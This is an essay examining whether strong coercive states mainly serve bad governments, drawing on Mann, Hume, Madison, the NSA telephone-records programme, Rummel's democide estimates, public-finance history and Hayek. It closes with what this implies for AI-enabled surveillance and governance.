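# Whether concentrated state power mainly serves bad governments, and what follows for governing advanced AI

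## What the question means: strong states, concentrated power and bad governments

A modern state keeps registers of who lives where, taxes incomes, runs police forces and armies, and has legal powers to search, detain and punish. Together these make up its coercive apparatus, the means by which it can compel people. Some political thinkers have long argued that this apparatus is most useful to bad rulers. Courts and statutes allow a lawful government to use only part of it, and such a government can usually rely on people's willingness to obey. A tyrant has no such limits and needs all of it. On this view, a state that strengthens its apparatus gives more power to the worst ruler it will ever have. Others argue that weak states protect nobody and that institutions can keep strong states accountable.

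People on both sides use "strong", "power" and "bad" in several senses, and a good part of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

### Capacity and concentration

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its own decisions, such as taxing, registering, policing and delivering services. Lindsey (2021), in *State Capacity*, a paper for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, uses the narrower definition of the economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, which is the ability to collect taxes, enforce law and order, and provide public goods. Neither definition requires the decisions to be good. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* notes that a government could score highly for state capacity by successfully suppressing every religion but one. In the formal theory that Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) present in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, elites accumulate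 capacity that is both productive and useful for controlling society.

A state can also have capacity without using it, which is why *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, a summary for general readers, describes capacity as "latent". For example, a population register used only to send vaccination letters could be used just as well to find people to arrest.

In everyday speech "the power of the state" covers two different things, which the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, pulled apart. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. Mann's illustration is a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and see it done, provided the man is at hand. Historically, anyone out of her sight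 was fairly safe. Give her a modern state's tax records, files and same-day enforcement and there would be nowhere to hide. Each kind of power can be high or low, which yields four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: a medieval European kingdom, governing through magnates, clergy and towns that controlled the means of government themselves | Bureaucratic: a present-day capitalist democracy, which taxes wages at source but whose leaders do not openly kill or expropriate their opponents |
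| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome, whose emperor had almost unlimited powers in principle and little reach without the help of other powerful groups | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, where rival groups could neither escape the state's reach nor act outside its chain of command |

Mann found no long-run trend in despotic power, which has come and gone since the early Mesopotamian city-states. But infrastructural power has grown throughout recorded history, with literacy, coinage, roads and the telegraph. The worry is roughly that states keep gaining the means to exercise power while the character of their rulers fluctuates.

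He did not think the two were fully independent in practice. A state with greater reach makes more binding rules and is more likely to hold despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities, even in democracies. But he also suspected that despotism had somewhat reduced the reach of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is an aside in his article rather than a finding, but it conflicts with the idea that tyrants get the most out of everything a state has.

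Concentrated state power means a strong coercive apparatus that a few people can direct without the consent of others. It falls within Mann's authoritarian category but is narrower, since a good postal service adds to infrastructural power without doing much to help anyone compel others. Checks prevent concentration by letting someone other than the ruler authorise, inspect, reverse, punish or refuse a use of power. A state can have both a lot of capacity and a lot of checks. The United States constitution divides vetoes among two legislative chambers, a separate executive, the courts and the individual states, because its framers distrusted central power. Lindsey points out that the country ran the Manhattan Project and built the interstate highways under this same constitution.

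### Three ways for a government to be bad

A government can be illegitimate because it took power through a coup, a conquest or a stolen election. It can be unaccountable, so that nobody outside it can inspect or reverse its actions, or punish it for them. Or it can aim to harm people under its rule by dispossessing, expelling or silencing them. These faults often occur together, but two cases show that they don't have to.

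A government can win a fair election and then, with the approval of most voters, drive a religious minority out of schools and jobs. It came to power fairly, but its aims are harmful. Its accountability is harder to judge, because voters could remove it but do not want to, so elections do not protect the minority. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, wrote in *Federalist 51* in 1788 that the rights of the minority are insecure once a common interest unites a majority. Such a government may also weaken the courts and the press that stand in its way. Political scientists call this gradual weakening of checks by an elected government democratic backsliding, and by the end of it the government is unaccountable as well.

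Suppose a king inherited his throne, taxes lightly and leaves his critics alone. He is illegitimate by modern standards and answers to nobody, yet he harms no one. Many people would rather live under him than under the elected persecutor, at least if they belonged to the minority. The classic reply appears in David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), which reports the common view of political writers that subjects without constitutional checks have no security except their rulers' good will, "that is, we shall have no security at all." The king's son will inherit the same police and may not be as mild.

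The damage a government does with its apparatus depends largely on how harmful its aims are. Accountability determines whether anyone can stop it, and matters even while the current ruler is harmless. In this argument, a government's origin matters mostly as a warning sign about its aims and accountability.

### Three readings of the claim

"Powerful states are mainly exploited by bad governments" could be a claim about frequency, that bad governments account for most uses of a coercive apparatus. It could instead be the asymmetric-use claim, that added coercive power increases what bad governments can do more than what good ones can do. Or it could be a claim about expected harm, that the expected damage over the life of the apparatus exceeds the expected benefit. Only the expected-harm claim settles whether to build the apparatus.

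A little algebra keeps them apart. Suppose a country links its identity register to its police files. Let *p* be the share of future years it will spend under a government with harmful aims. Let *h* be the extra harm per year that the linked register makes possible under such a government, and *b* the extra benefit per year under a decent one, both measured by their effects on people. The asymmetric-use claim then amounts to *h* > *b*. The expected-harm reading is

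*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If the register does five times as much harm in a badly governed year as it does good in a well-governed one, and the country is badly governed one year in ten, the asymmetric-use claim holds. The register is still worth having, because its expected harm is 0.5 and its expected benefit is 0.9. It does more harm than good once more than one year in six is bad, or more than one in 21 if the harm is twenty times the benefit. If the harm and benefit are equal and 60 per cent of years are bad, the asymmetric-use claim fails, but the register still does more harm than good.

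Frequency can differ from both. A decent government might consult the register millions of times a year to pay pensions and trace tax debts, and its successor might use it once, to list people to deport. Nearly all the uses are good, but the single bad one may outweigh them. Conversely, if most of the world's governments were unaccountable, most uses of state power would be theirs even if the power helped every kind of government equally.

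The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out at least one important effect. It treats *p* as fixed, but a stronger apparatus might raise *p* by attracting bad rulers or helping them stay in office. The formula still makes it easier to find the main point of disagreement. A defender of strong states can accept that tyrants gain more from each new power and still favour building it, because they think tyranny is unlikely or that checks would keep *h* small. The benefit *b* also has to include what the apparatus prevents, such as crime, epidemics and invasion.

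### When the claim is empty

There is a way to make the argument unbeatable, and it ruins it. If a government counts as bad *because* it exploits its apparatus, then of course bad governments are the ones that exploit it. No historical record could show otherwise. The economist Bryan Caplan makes the mirror-image complaint about the case for strong states in *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand*. If bloated or inefficient government does not count as high capacity, he argues, then praise of state capacity is scarcely better than saying "Good government is good; bad government is bad." (Caplan also doubts that capacity is what made rich countries rich, a separate dispute.)

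The solution is to classify governments by features that can be observed before they use the power and independently of it. These include how they took office, whether a court, legislature or newspaper could overrule or expose them on the day the new power arrived, and what they had publicly promised to do. The harmful-aims sense of "bad government" needs the most care, because people usually infer a government's aims from its acts.

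Evidence can now count against the claim. It would count against asymmetric use if accountable governments gained as much from larger police forces or better registers, in crimes solved or taxes collected, as unaccountable governments gained in control. It would also count against asymmetric use if accountable governments abused such tools about as badly as unaccountable ones, though that finding would hardly reassure anyone about strong states. And if bad successors usually found the old apparatus useless or had to build their own, there would be little need to worry about what a good government leaves behind.

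The Niskanen Center's *The numbers show governments that follow the law are actually stronger* reports that states have more capacity where leaders follow the rules, under both democratic and authoritarian regimes. This counts against the view that law keeps good governments from using a powerful state, but less than it seems to. The measure covers a government's general ability to accomplish its aims, with no separate score for coercion, and we can't tell from a correlation whether obeying the law makes states strong or whether strong states find it easier to obey the law. A ruler who wants only to crush the opposition may also need far less capacity than one who wants to run a health service.

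### An old problem for constitution-makers

Hume's essay also contains the best-known statement of the underlying attitude. In designing a constitution, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no end but private interest. He did not believe that every man was one, and he found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". His explanation was that people are more honest in private than in public life, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else's. The maxim is therefore a rule for designing constitutions, not a forecast of who will govern. Later in the essay, Hume noted that the power of the crown always rests with a single person. Because rulers differ in ambition and ability, a power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another", and no fixed amount is right for every ruler.

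Alexander Hamilton adopted the knave maxim, according to the National Constitution Center's edition of Hume's essay, and his co-author Madison applied the same suspicion to the design of government. "You must first enable the government to control the governed," Madison wrote in *Federalist 51*, and then oblige it to control itself. He proposed giving each branch the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others, so that ambition would "counteract ambition."

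Two centuries later, the political scientist Barry Weingast described the problem in economic terms. A state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it, so owners will not invest unless something restrains the state. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) credited federalism with providing that restraint and protecting markets in both England and the United States.

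These writers all took a capable state as given and concentrated on how to check it. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, goes further in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, where he argues that individual rights and the rule of law historically depended on strong central governments with high fiscal and administrative capacity. On his account, liberty in any rich sense belonged to the great estate in medieval times, and serfs had none. If he is right, a weak state leaves local lords free to coerce people.

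### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the case against building up coercive power runs like this:

1. **Unequal use.** Added coercive power does more for governments that are unaccountable or harmful in their aims than for accountable and well-meaning ones, because law restrains the latter and they need coercion less.
2. **Bad rulers and power.** A powerful apparatus attracts people who would misuse it, or corrupts the people who hold it.
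3. **Inheritance.** The apparatus outlasts the government that built it, so one built by an accountable government can pass to an unaccountable one. This is the inheritance problem.
4. **Weak checks.** The checks that restrained the builders will not reliably restrain their successors.

Therefore building up the apparatus will probably do more harm than good.

The argument might survive a weak second premise if the others are strong, but it depends on the premise that checks are weak. Unequal use makes *h* large relative to *b*. The premise about bad rulers raises *p*, and inheritance is why *p* is above zero even for a country that is well governed today. If checks could reliably restrain a bad successor, *h* would shrink towards zero and the other three premises would matter little, which is why Madison and Weingast focused on checks.

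Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because it seems to bear on most of these premises. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, saw the dispute as a warning. He argued that much bulk surveillance is already legal in America and has been impractical only because no agency has the staff to watch every camera and read every message. AI surveillance, the use of AI to identify, track or assess people from images, communications or records, removes that limit. Patel rejected the reply that an elected government is entitled to such help, and he feared that a would-be despot could use broad powers to regulate AI as a weapon. Anthropic's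 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants new civil-liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. A longer-term fear is about advanced AI that could do most of the work of officials, analysts and soldiers. States have historically relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats that reliance as a large part of what made them responsive. A state that could replace its officials and soldiers would therefore have less reason to respond to its citizens. The researcher Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to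 AI workforces. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn that AI could entrench authoritarian practices by strengthening the state, but also that its rapid spread to private hands could leave states unable to govern.

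## Do bad governments get more out of a powerful state than good ones?

Two reasons support the premise that bad governments use more of a state's power than good ones. The law bars accountable governments from the most coercive uses of that power, such as locking up a critic without charge. These governments also get by consent much of what a tyrant has to compel. The political scientist Margaret Levi called the way most people pay tax in such states "quasi-voluntary compliance". They pay because they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and their neighbours are paying too, so officials have to chase only those who hold out. Police similarly depend on witnesses being willing to cooperate.

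Each ground has a weakness. A legal ban restrains a government only if someone enforces it. Consent may itself be a source of power, in which case restrained governments could end up with more power than tyrants.

### The telephone records

From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, collected telephone records in bulk. The records gave the date, time and length of each call and the numbers at either end, but not the content. Until early 2006 the president authorised the collection himself, renewing his order every 30 to 45 days. Then the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, began approving it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed it.

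Analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", a telephone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could retrieve every number in contact with the seed, then repeat the step twice on the numbers they found. If each telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the three steps would return about a million numbers. From 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically on all approved seeds and keep the results in a separate store.

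The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, reviewed the programme with access to classified material and reported in January 2014. It could not identify a case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not involved in planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, they mostly provided extra leads on people the FBI was already investigating or showed that foreign plots had no link to the United States.

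A narrower successor program did little better. The NSA wrote 15 reports from call detail records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*). After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action, while the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

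So an enormous database gave a lawful government very little. An unaccountable government would have used it for easier tasks. It is hard to find an unknown terrorist among hundreds of millions of callers, but one search can show who telephoned a particular journalist on a given day or list a known protest organiser's contacts. A ruler who doesn't mind accusing the wrong people can use even the poor leads. The Board warned that officials could use such records to harass, blackmail or intimidate people, though it had seen no evidence of anyone at the NSA doing so.

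This is reasonable evidence that *b*, the yearly benefit under a decent government, was small for this tool. It provides no direct evidence of *h*, the harm under a bad one, because no such government held the database. It also covers only one programme, and the same Board later judged that another NSA programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, had been valuable against terrorism.

The case fits poorly with the idea that law restrains accountable governments. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the Board's chairman told a congressional committee that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The section lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting new records every day without any particular investigation in view. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with parts of this analysis, but all five had access to the same compliance history,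 and Medine reported no significant intentional misuse and no sign of bad faith. The rules on searching seem to have restrained how officials used the database, but the law did not stop them from building it or from collecting records for more than a decade.

### Who did the killing

Mass killing is the worst thing a government can do with its power, and regimes differ greatly in how much of it they do. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated the toll of what he called democide, the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments, at home or abroad. It covers executions, deliberate famines, deaths in labour camps and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not deaths in battle. He put the toll from 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million, and thought it could conceivably be near 360 million. A handful of communist regimes and Nazi Germany accounted for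 about 128 million. Democracies killed roughly two million people this way, about 1 per cent of the 203 million who died in democide and war together.

Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely" from over 8,100 estimates of killings by 219 regimes and groups, which he gathered from more than a thousand sources. He added up the low and high estimates for each type of regime. The totals were highest for totalitarian regimes, lower for authoritarian ones and lowest for democracies, and the ranges did not overlap.

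The individual figures are uncertain. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff thinks Rummel nearly always favoured the highest guesses, though she credits him with giving ranges where reliable counts are impossible. He later raised his total to 262 million, after increasing his figure for colonial killing and deciding that the Chinese famine of 1959–61 was an intended result of policy. The decision about the famine alone added tens of millions of deaths.

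Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, examined Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia in detail. He found that they rested largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors, and that demographic research pointed to far fewer deaths. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but Dulić rejected this, particularly where the high and low guesses are so far apart. Rummel disputed the critique, and Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, answered that Rummel had avoided its central point, the quality of his sources.

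Better numbers probably wouldn't reverse the ranking. Even if the figure for the communist regimes and Nazi Germany were double the true number, they would still have killed about 30 times as many people as Rummel attributes to democracies. To reverse the ranking, that figure would have to be enormously too high or the one for democracies far too low, which is a real possibility for deaths in the colonies.

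Harff's more important objection is that a regime's power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause of mass violence." Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, but its executions number in the hundreds. In 1989–90, Sri Lanka's democratic government sent out military squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. Research on genocide points to other conditions, such as an abrupt change of rulers, a major armed challenge, rule by an ethnic minority or an ideology that marks some group for exclusion.

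Another problem with using Rummel's work to support the premise is that he did not measure the size of the state apparatus. By "Power" he means arbitrary power, which is close to Mann's despotic power. The regime he ranked as most lethal in proportion to population, the Khmer Rouge, killed over 31 per cent of Cambodia's people in less than four years by his estimate, yet it ran a poor, wrecked country with hardly any modern administration. His figures are good evidence that unchecked rulers are dangerous, but they don't show how much more dangerous such rulers become with better files and more police.

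The anthropologist James Scott came closer to that question in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of grand schemes that ended in disaster, among them Soviet collectivisation and the forced settlement of Tanzanian peasants in planned villages. He thought the worst disasters needed four conditions together:

1. The state makes society legible, that is, it imposes maps, registers, surnames and standard plots so that officials can see and manage people from the centre.
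2. The planners hold what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that they can redesign society scientifically.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the plan.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or colonial rule.

Of Scott's four conditions for state-made disaster, the one most like an apparatus is legibility, the state's ability to identify and record its people and land. Scott argues that welfare states need legibility as much as despots do, and that it becomes catastrophic only in combination with the other three conditions: a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. This fits the premise that bad governments get more out of a powerful state, because democratic and authoritarian planners can have the same records, but only authoritarian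 planners can use them to force people off the land en masse.

His cases also complicate it. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, wanted schools, clinics and clean water for the peasants his officials moved. His aims were not harmful, but no one could tell him to stop. Force also got him much less than he wanted. Officials could move some five million people within a few years but could not make them farm well on unfamiliar land. Coercion works well for moving and removing people, but poorly for getting work out of them that depends on their own knowledge.

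### Elected governments abroad

How small the elected governments' share looks depends partly on where one looks. Almost all the victims Rummel attributes to them were foreigners killed in wartime. Besides the bombing of German and Japanese cities, his list includes American massacres of Filipinos after 1899, the British blockade that starved German civilians during and after the First World War, British concentration camps in South Africa, and French killings in Algeria.

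He thought these cases supported his principle. In each one, he wrote, officials acted in secret, behind lies and censorship, so voters could not restrain them. Secrecy explains only some of the cases. The British government did tell Parliament that its bombers were attacking military targets when the policy was to destroy workers' housing. But the camps of the South African War of 1899–1902, in which British commanders confined Boer families and Black Africans, became a public scandal in 1901. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse visited them and reported what she saw, opposition politicians took up the cause, and the government sent a commission of inquiry. The publicity improved conditions, but late, and more for the white inmates than for the Black ones. By the end of the war some 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans had died in the camps.

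A simpler explanation is that the victims had no vote. The British cabinet was accountable to British voters, but it was about as unaccountable to the people in the camps as a conqueror would have been. Elections, courts and newspapers at home protect outsiders only when insiders care enough to use them on the outsiders' behalf. If we classify governments by how they treat the people who can remove them, we will underestimate *h* for everyone else. A comparison of "good" and "bad" governments therefore needs to specify whom the power is used on.

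### Restraint as a source of power

The history of public borrowing suggests that legal limits can increase a government's usable power, rather than reduce it as the premise assumes.

A king who can do as he likes cannot credibly promise to repay a loan. The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England forced loans on wealthy subjects and repaid late or not at all, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt, so lenders gave little. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, met regularly and could hold ministers to account, and many of the state's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), traced the growth in borrowing that followed. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to close to £17 million in 1697, after nearly nine years of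 war with France, and to about £54 million by 1720. Interest on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent a year in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by the late 1730s. In Mann's terms, the ruler's despotic power fell and the state's infrastructural power rose, and North and Weingast argued that the first change caused the second.

Part of the story may be wrong. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later showed that the cost of British borrowing stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, a long time for investors to take to recognize a credible promise. Wars, new taxes and better financial markets came in the same years. *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism* (Murphy and O'Reilly 2020) cites work by Gary Cox suggesting that the revolution's most tangible result may have been higher tax revenue rather than safer property. Either way, the monarchy constrained by Parliament had far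 more money than the one that had tried to rule without it.

The history of one country can't separate the effect of constitutional limits from the effects of everything else happening at the time, so the economist Mark Dincecco compared eleven states in *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (2009). He classed a state as centralised once it had a uniform national tax system, and as limited once parliament had a regular constitutional right to control the budget. France, for example, centralised in 1790 and became stably limited only in 1870. Dincecco used regressions to compare revenue per head under the different regimes, and separately tested each revenue series for breaks without specifying in advance when the political changes happened. Centralised and limited regimes raised significantly more per head than fragmented and absolutist ones,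 and many of the breaks fell near the political changes.

His results also leave room for the other view, because centralising the tax system, one of the two changes he links to higher revenue, is the kind of increase in state power that sceptics fear. Growing wealth and industry may also have made countries both more able to tax and more insistent on having parliaments, and regressions of this sort cannot fully rule this out. But European public finance up to 1913 gives no reason to think that absolutism was the way to raise revenue.

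The political theorist Stephen Holmes generalized this in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), arguing that limited government can be more powerful than unlimited government. He took the argument partly from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century thinker who defended absolute monarchy but advised kings to limit their own power. A king who cannot cancel his debts can borrow, one who leaves judgment to independent courts escapes the resentment of people who lose their cases, and one who allows criticism hears about mistakes before they ruin him. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which let people say things they could not say without them.

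Holmes's mechanism works only when the ruler needs something that people can withhold, such as a loan, honest tax returns, information or effort. A ruler who only wants somebody dead or silent needs nothing from that person. Power gained by consent also does not stay under the control of those who consented. For example, the money that British lenders entrusted to Parliament paid for fleets and colonial wars.

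### Did capable states cause the prosperity?

Economists who defend strong states often also say that state capacity made countries rich. If so, decent governments would benefit greatly from a powerful state, and the premise that bad governments get more out of one would be harder to defend.

In an essay for Econlib, Caplan invents a rival theory in which "social capacity" explains why health, wealth, safety and culture go together. The theory predicts correctly but doesn't explain why some societies have so much social capacity. He thinks state capacity has the same defect, since its defenders can attribute any government's failure to a lack of it. He also suspects that wealth may lead to big government rather than the reverse, because only a large host can feed a large parasite.

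A reader's comment under the essay points out that it can be hard to tell what a government is unable to do from what it chooses not to do. It is unclear which explains the American government's failure to stamp out illegal drugs, because officials disagree about how much enforcement they want, so there is no single goal to compare with the results. The same problem affects any comparison of good and bad governments. A democracy may look worse at tracking its citizens than its authoritarian neighbour because it has decided to spend the money on roads, when it could be just as capable of tracking them.

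Two other economists, Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter, attribute the lack of rich countries with weak states to survivorship bias, as Murphy and O'Reilly recount. A prosperous territory that can't defend itself is an attractive target, so either a stronger neighbour absorbs it or it builds its own army and tax office. Centuries later, every rich place has a strong state, even if that state did nothing to make it rich. On this account, state capacity has a real benefit in protecting wealth from other states, but only because other strong states exist.

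Murphy and O'Reilly tested the relationship on modern data. They related countries' growth to how capable the state was and how free the economy was on a ten-point scale that covers the size of government, courts and property rights, sound money, trade and regulation. Their main results compare each country with itself over time and allow for shocks common to all countries. If freedom and capacity reinforce each other, each should do more for growth when the other is high.

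They found the opposite on three of their four measures of capacity. In the version that uses a standard score for government effectiveness, the effect of one extra point of economic freedom on annual growth, in percentage points, is

0.58 − 0.45 × (effectiveness),

where effectiveness is zero for an average state. For an extremely ineffective state, three units below average, this comes to nearly two points of extra growth a year. For an average state it is a little over half a point, and for one slightly more than a unit above average it is nothing. The effect of extra capacity likewise shrinks as freedom rises. On the same estimates it reaches zero at a freedom score of about 5.8, a little below the sample average of 6.6, though over most of the range it is too imprecise to tell from zero. Murphy and O'Reilly conclude that the two are substitutes, and that capacity has some role in growth,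 "if an auxiliary one".

They see this as a partial answer to Caplan, because comparing within countries removes the effect of slow-changing culture, and to Geloso and Salter, because the analysis controls for initial wealth. It is a weaker answer to the survivorship argument, which concerns centuries when states conquered one another, because their data begin in 1970, when conquest had become rare. Economic freedom also differs from checks on rulers, so the finding doesn't refute Holmes. It does undercut the confident claim that free countries gain a great deal of growth from each increase in state capacity.

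### Power that protects

Growth is a narrow measure of the benefits of state power, which for Samuel Hammond include liberty. In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, Hammond (2020) calls Abraham Lincoln's abolition of slavery and restoration of the union perhaps the most liberty-enhancing use of state capacity in American history. In a later essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he compares Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both countries have mountains and strong local loyalties. Switzerland is among the most decentralised countries in the world, and it has stable courts and a stable federal order. Afghanistan lacked these, and the Taliban found people willing to accept a much harsher kind of order.

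Hammond recognizes that the same methods can serve good or bad ends. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept rats out since the early 1950s with a control zone on its border, armed inspectors, poison and public education. Using the same methods against people would be genocide. He thinks nobody in Alberta needs to worry about that, because Canada has a humane culture and constitutional law, and the agriculture ministry has a narrow remit.

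His historical claim explains private oppression better than it supports central power in general. Slaveholders had also relied on a capable federal government, which obliged officials in free states to return people who had escaped. In the 1860s, different people directed that power and used it for a different purpose.

Little Rock in 1957 is a clearer case of an accountable government getting something valuable from coercive force, which it used against another elected government. Three years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, the elected governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of Central High School. President Eisenhower took the Guard under federal command and sent in about a thousand paratroopers, who escorted the pupils to class. Goodwill in Washington alone would not have got them in. The benefit had limits,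 since Faubus closed the city's high schools the following year.

Public health offers benefits on the same scale as the killings Rummel counted. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, by a common estimate, before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Much of the vaccination depended on consent. When the disease reached New York in 1947, the city reported vaccinating over six million people in about a month, most of whom came voluntarily. But in parts of South Asia in the 1970s, some vaccinators broke into houses and held people down. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958 and supplied a large share of the vaccine, which shows that an unaccountable government can also use its reach to do a great deal of good.

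### Where the premise holds

The evidence is mixed because it concerns different powers. The asymmetric-use claim looks wrong for taxing and delivering services. Both depend on people's continued cooperation, and people can see what they get in return and cooperate less if they feel cheated. Restrained governments have done at least as well at both as unrestrained ones, and the English and European revenue figures suggest they have done considerably better.

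Secret surveillance and detention without trial, by contrast, don't require the target's cooperation. Secrecy also removes the bargain, because citizens can't withhold consent from a programme they have never heard of, and outsiders can't find out whether it works. It is plausible that bad governments get more out of these powers than good ones do, as the telephone records suggest, although none of the studies above isolates the harm done by additional surveillance.

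Open coercion, such as policing or sending troops to Little Rock, falls somewhere in between. It can be very useful to a decent government, and it is visible enough for courts and voters to object.

It is hard to build only the useful powers because they rely on the same tools as the dangerous ones, as with the register used to send the vaccination letters. Even a tax office that isn't used to target anyone has records of where nearly every adult lives, who employs them and how much they earn.

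## Does power attract bad rulers, or make rulers bad?

How dangerous those records are depends on who ends up controlling them. The premise about bad rulers contains two claims. The selection claim is that powerful offices attract people who want to misuse them, or promote such people once they are inside. The corruption claim is that holding power makes people worse.

A single ruler's career rarely shows whether power attracted a bad ruler or made one. When Robert Mugabe became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, he promised reconciliation and appointed white ministers to his cabinet. Within three years his army's Fifth Brigade was killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main rival had most of his support. Perhaps office changed him, or perhaps he had always been willing to use such violence but had lacked the soldiers to carry it out.

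### Hayek's argument

The best-known argument for selection is a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, was answering people who thought that the Nazi state was cruel because thugs happened to have seized it, and that decent people could run the same system for good ends. Hayek thought the system itself would pick the thugs. His argument goes roughly like this:

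1. A government that plans the whole of social life needs a large body of supporters who agree on what the plan is for.
2. Educated people tend to disagree about values, so the largest group that agrees will consist of people with the least independent views. The leader adds gullible people, who will accept any creed if they hear it loudly and often enough.
3. People agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task, so the leader gives them an enemy.
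4. Once a single goal overrides everything else, no general moral rule can stand in its way. The leader alone decides what the goal requires, so he needs assistants with no convictions of their own.
5. Such posts have little to offer decent people. But somebody has to run the secret police and the camps, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power."

A government needs mass agreement on a single plan only if it means to direct most of the economy and society. A parliamentary coalition's supporters can want quite different things, because they only have to agree on the next few years' taxes and laws. The demand for assistants without convictions depends on something close to one-party rule, since elsewhere an official who refuses an order can go to a court or a newspaper, or find another employer.

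Uniting people against an enemy is a way to win power in any system with elections, as elected leaders who persecute minorities show. Wherever cruel jobs exist, they probably also select for people who can stand doing them. One-party rule makes it easier to rise from those jobs to the top. Yuri Andropov, for example, headed the KGB, the Soviet security service, for fifteen years before he became leader of the Soviet Union.

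The step about education is the weakest in Hayek's argument. He offered no evidence for it, and German history contradicts it. Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, a year before the party first won the most votes in a national election.

The remaining argument is that offices whose work includes cruelty will tend to fill up with people willing to be cruel, whereas a tax office or a vaccination service has much less need of them. In the full text of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also gives a reason for worry that doesn't depend on anyone's character. He argues that uniting power that many people used to hold separately creates far more of it than existed before, and that splitting it up reduces the total. He would rather avoid creating the power than search for good people to hold it.

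### Who wants to work for the government?

Economists have tested a more modest version of the selection claim, that dishonest people are more drawn to government jobs. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. Each roll paid between half a rupee for a one and three rupees for a six. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 42 honest rolls total 147 points on average and reach 173 only about 1% of the time. About a third of the students reported 173 or more.

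The students who reported more points were more likely to want a government job. Reporting one standard deviation more points was associated with a 4.2 percentage point higher chance of preferring one. Students above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer one than students below it, though this difference was only marginally significant. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity also tended to prefer government jobs.

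To check whether cheating at dice for pocket money predicts corruption on the job, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance researchers had been recording on surprise visits for two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing their pay. A nurse's total did not predict whether the doctor at the same health centre turned up, so the link probably did not just reflect badly run clinics.

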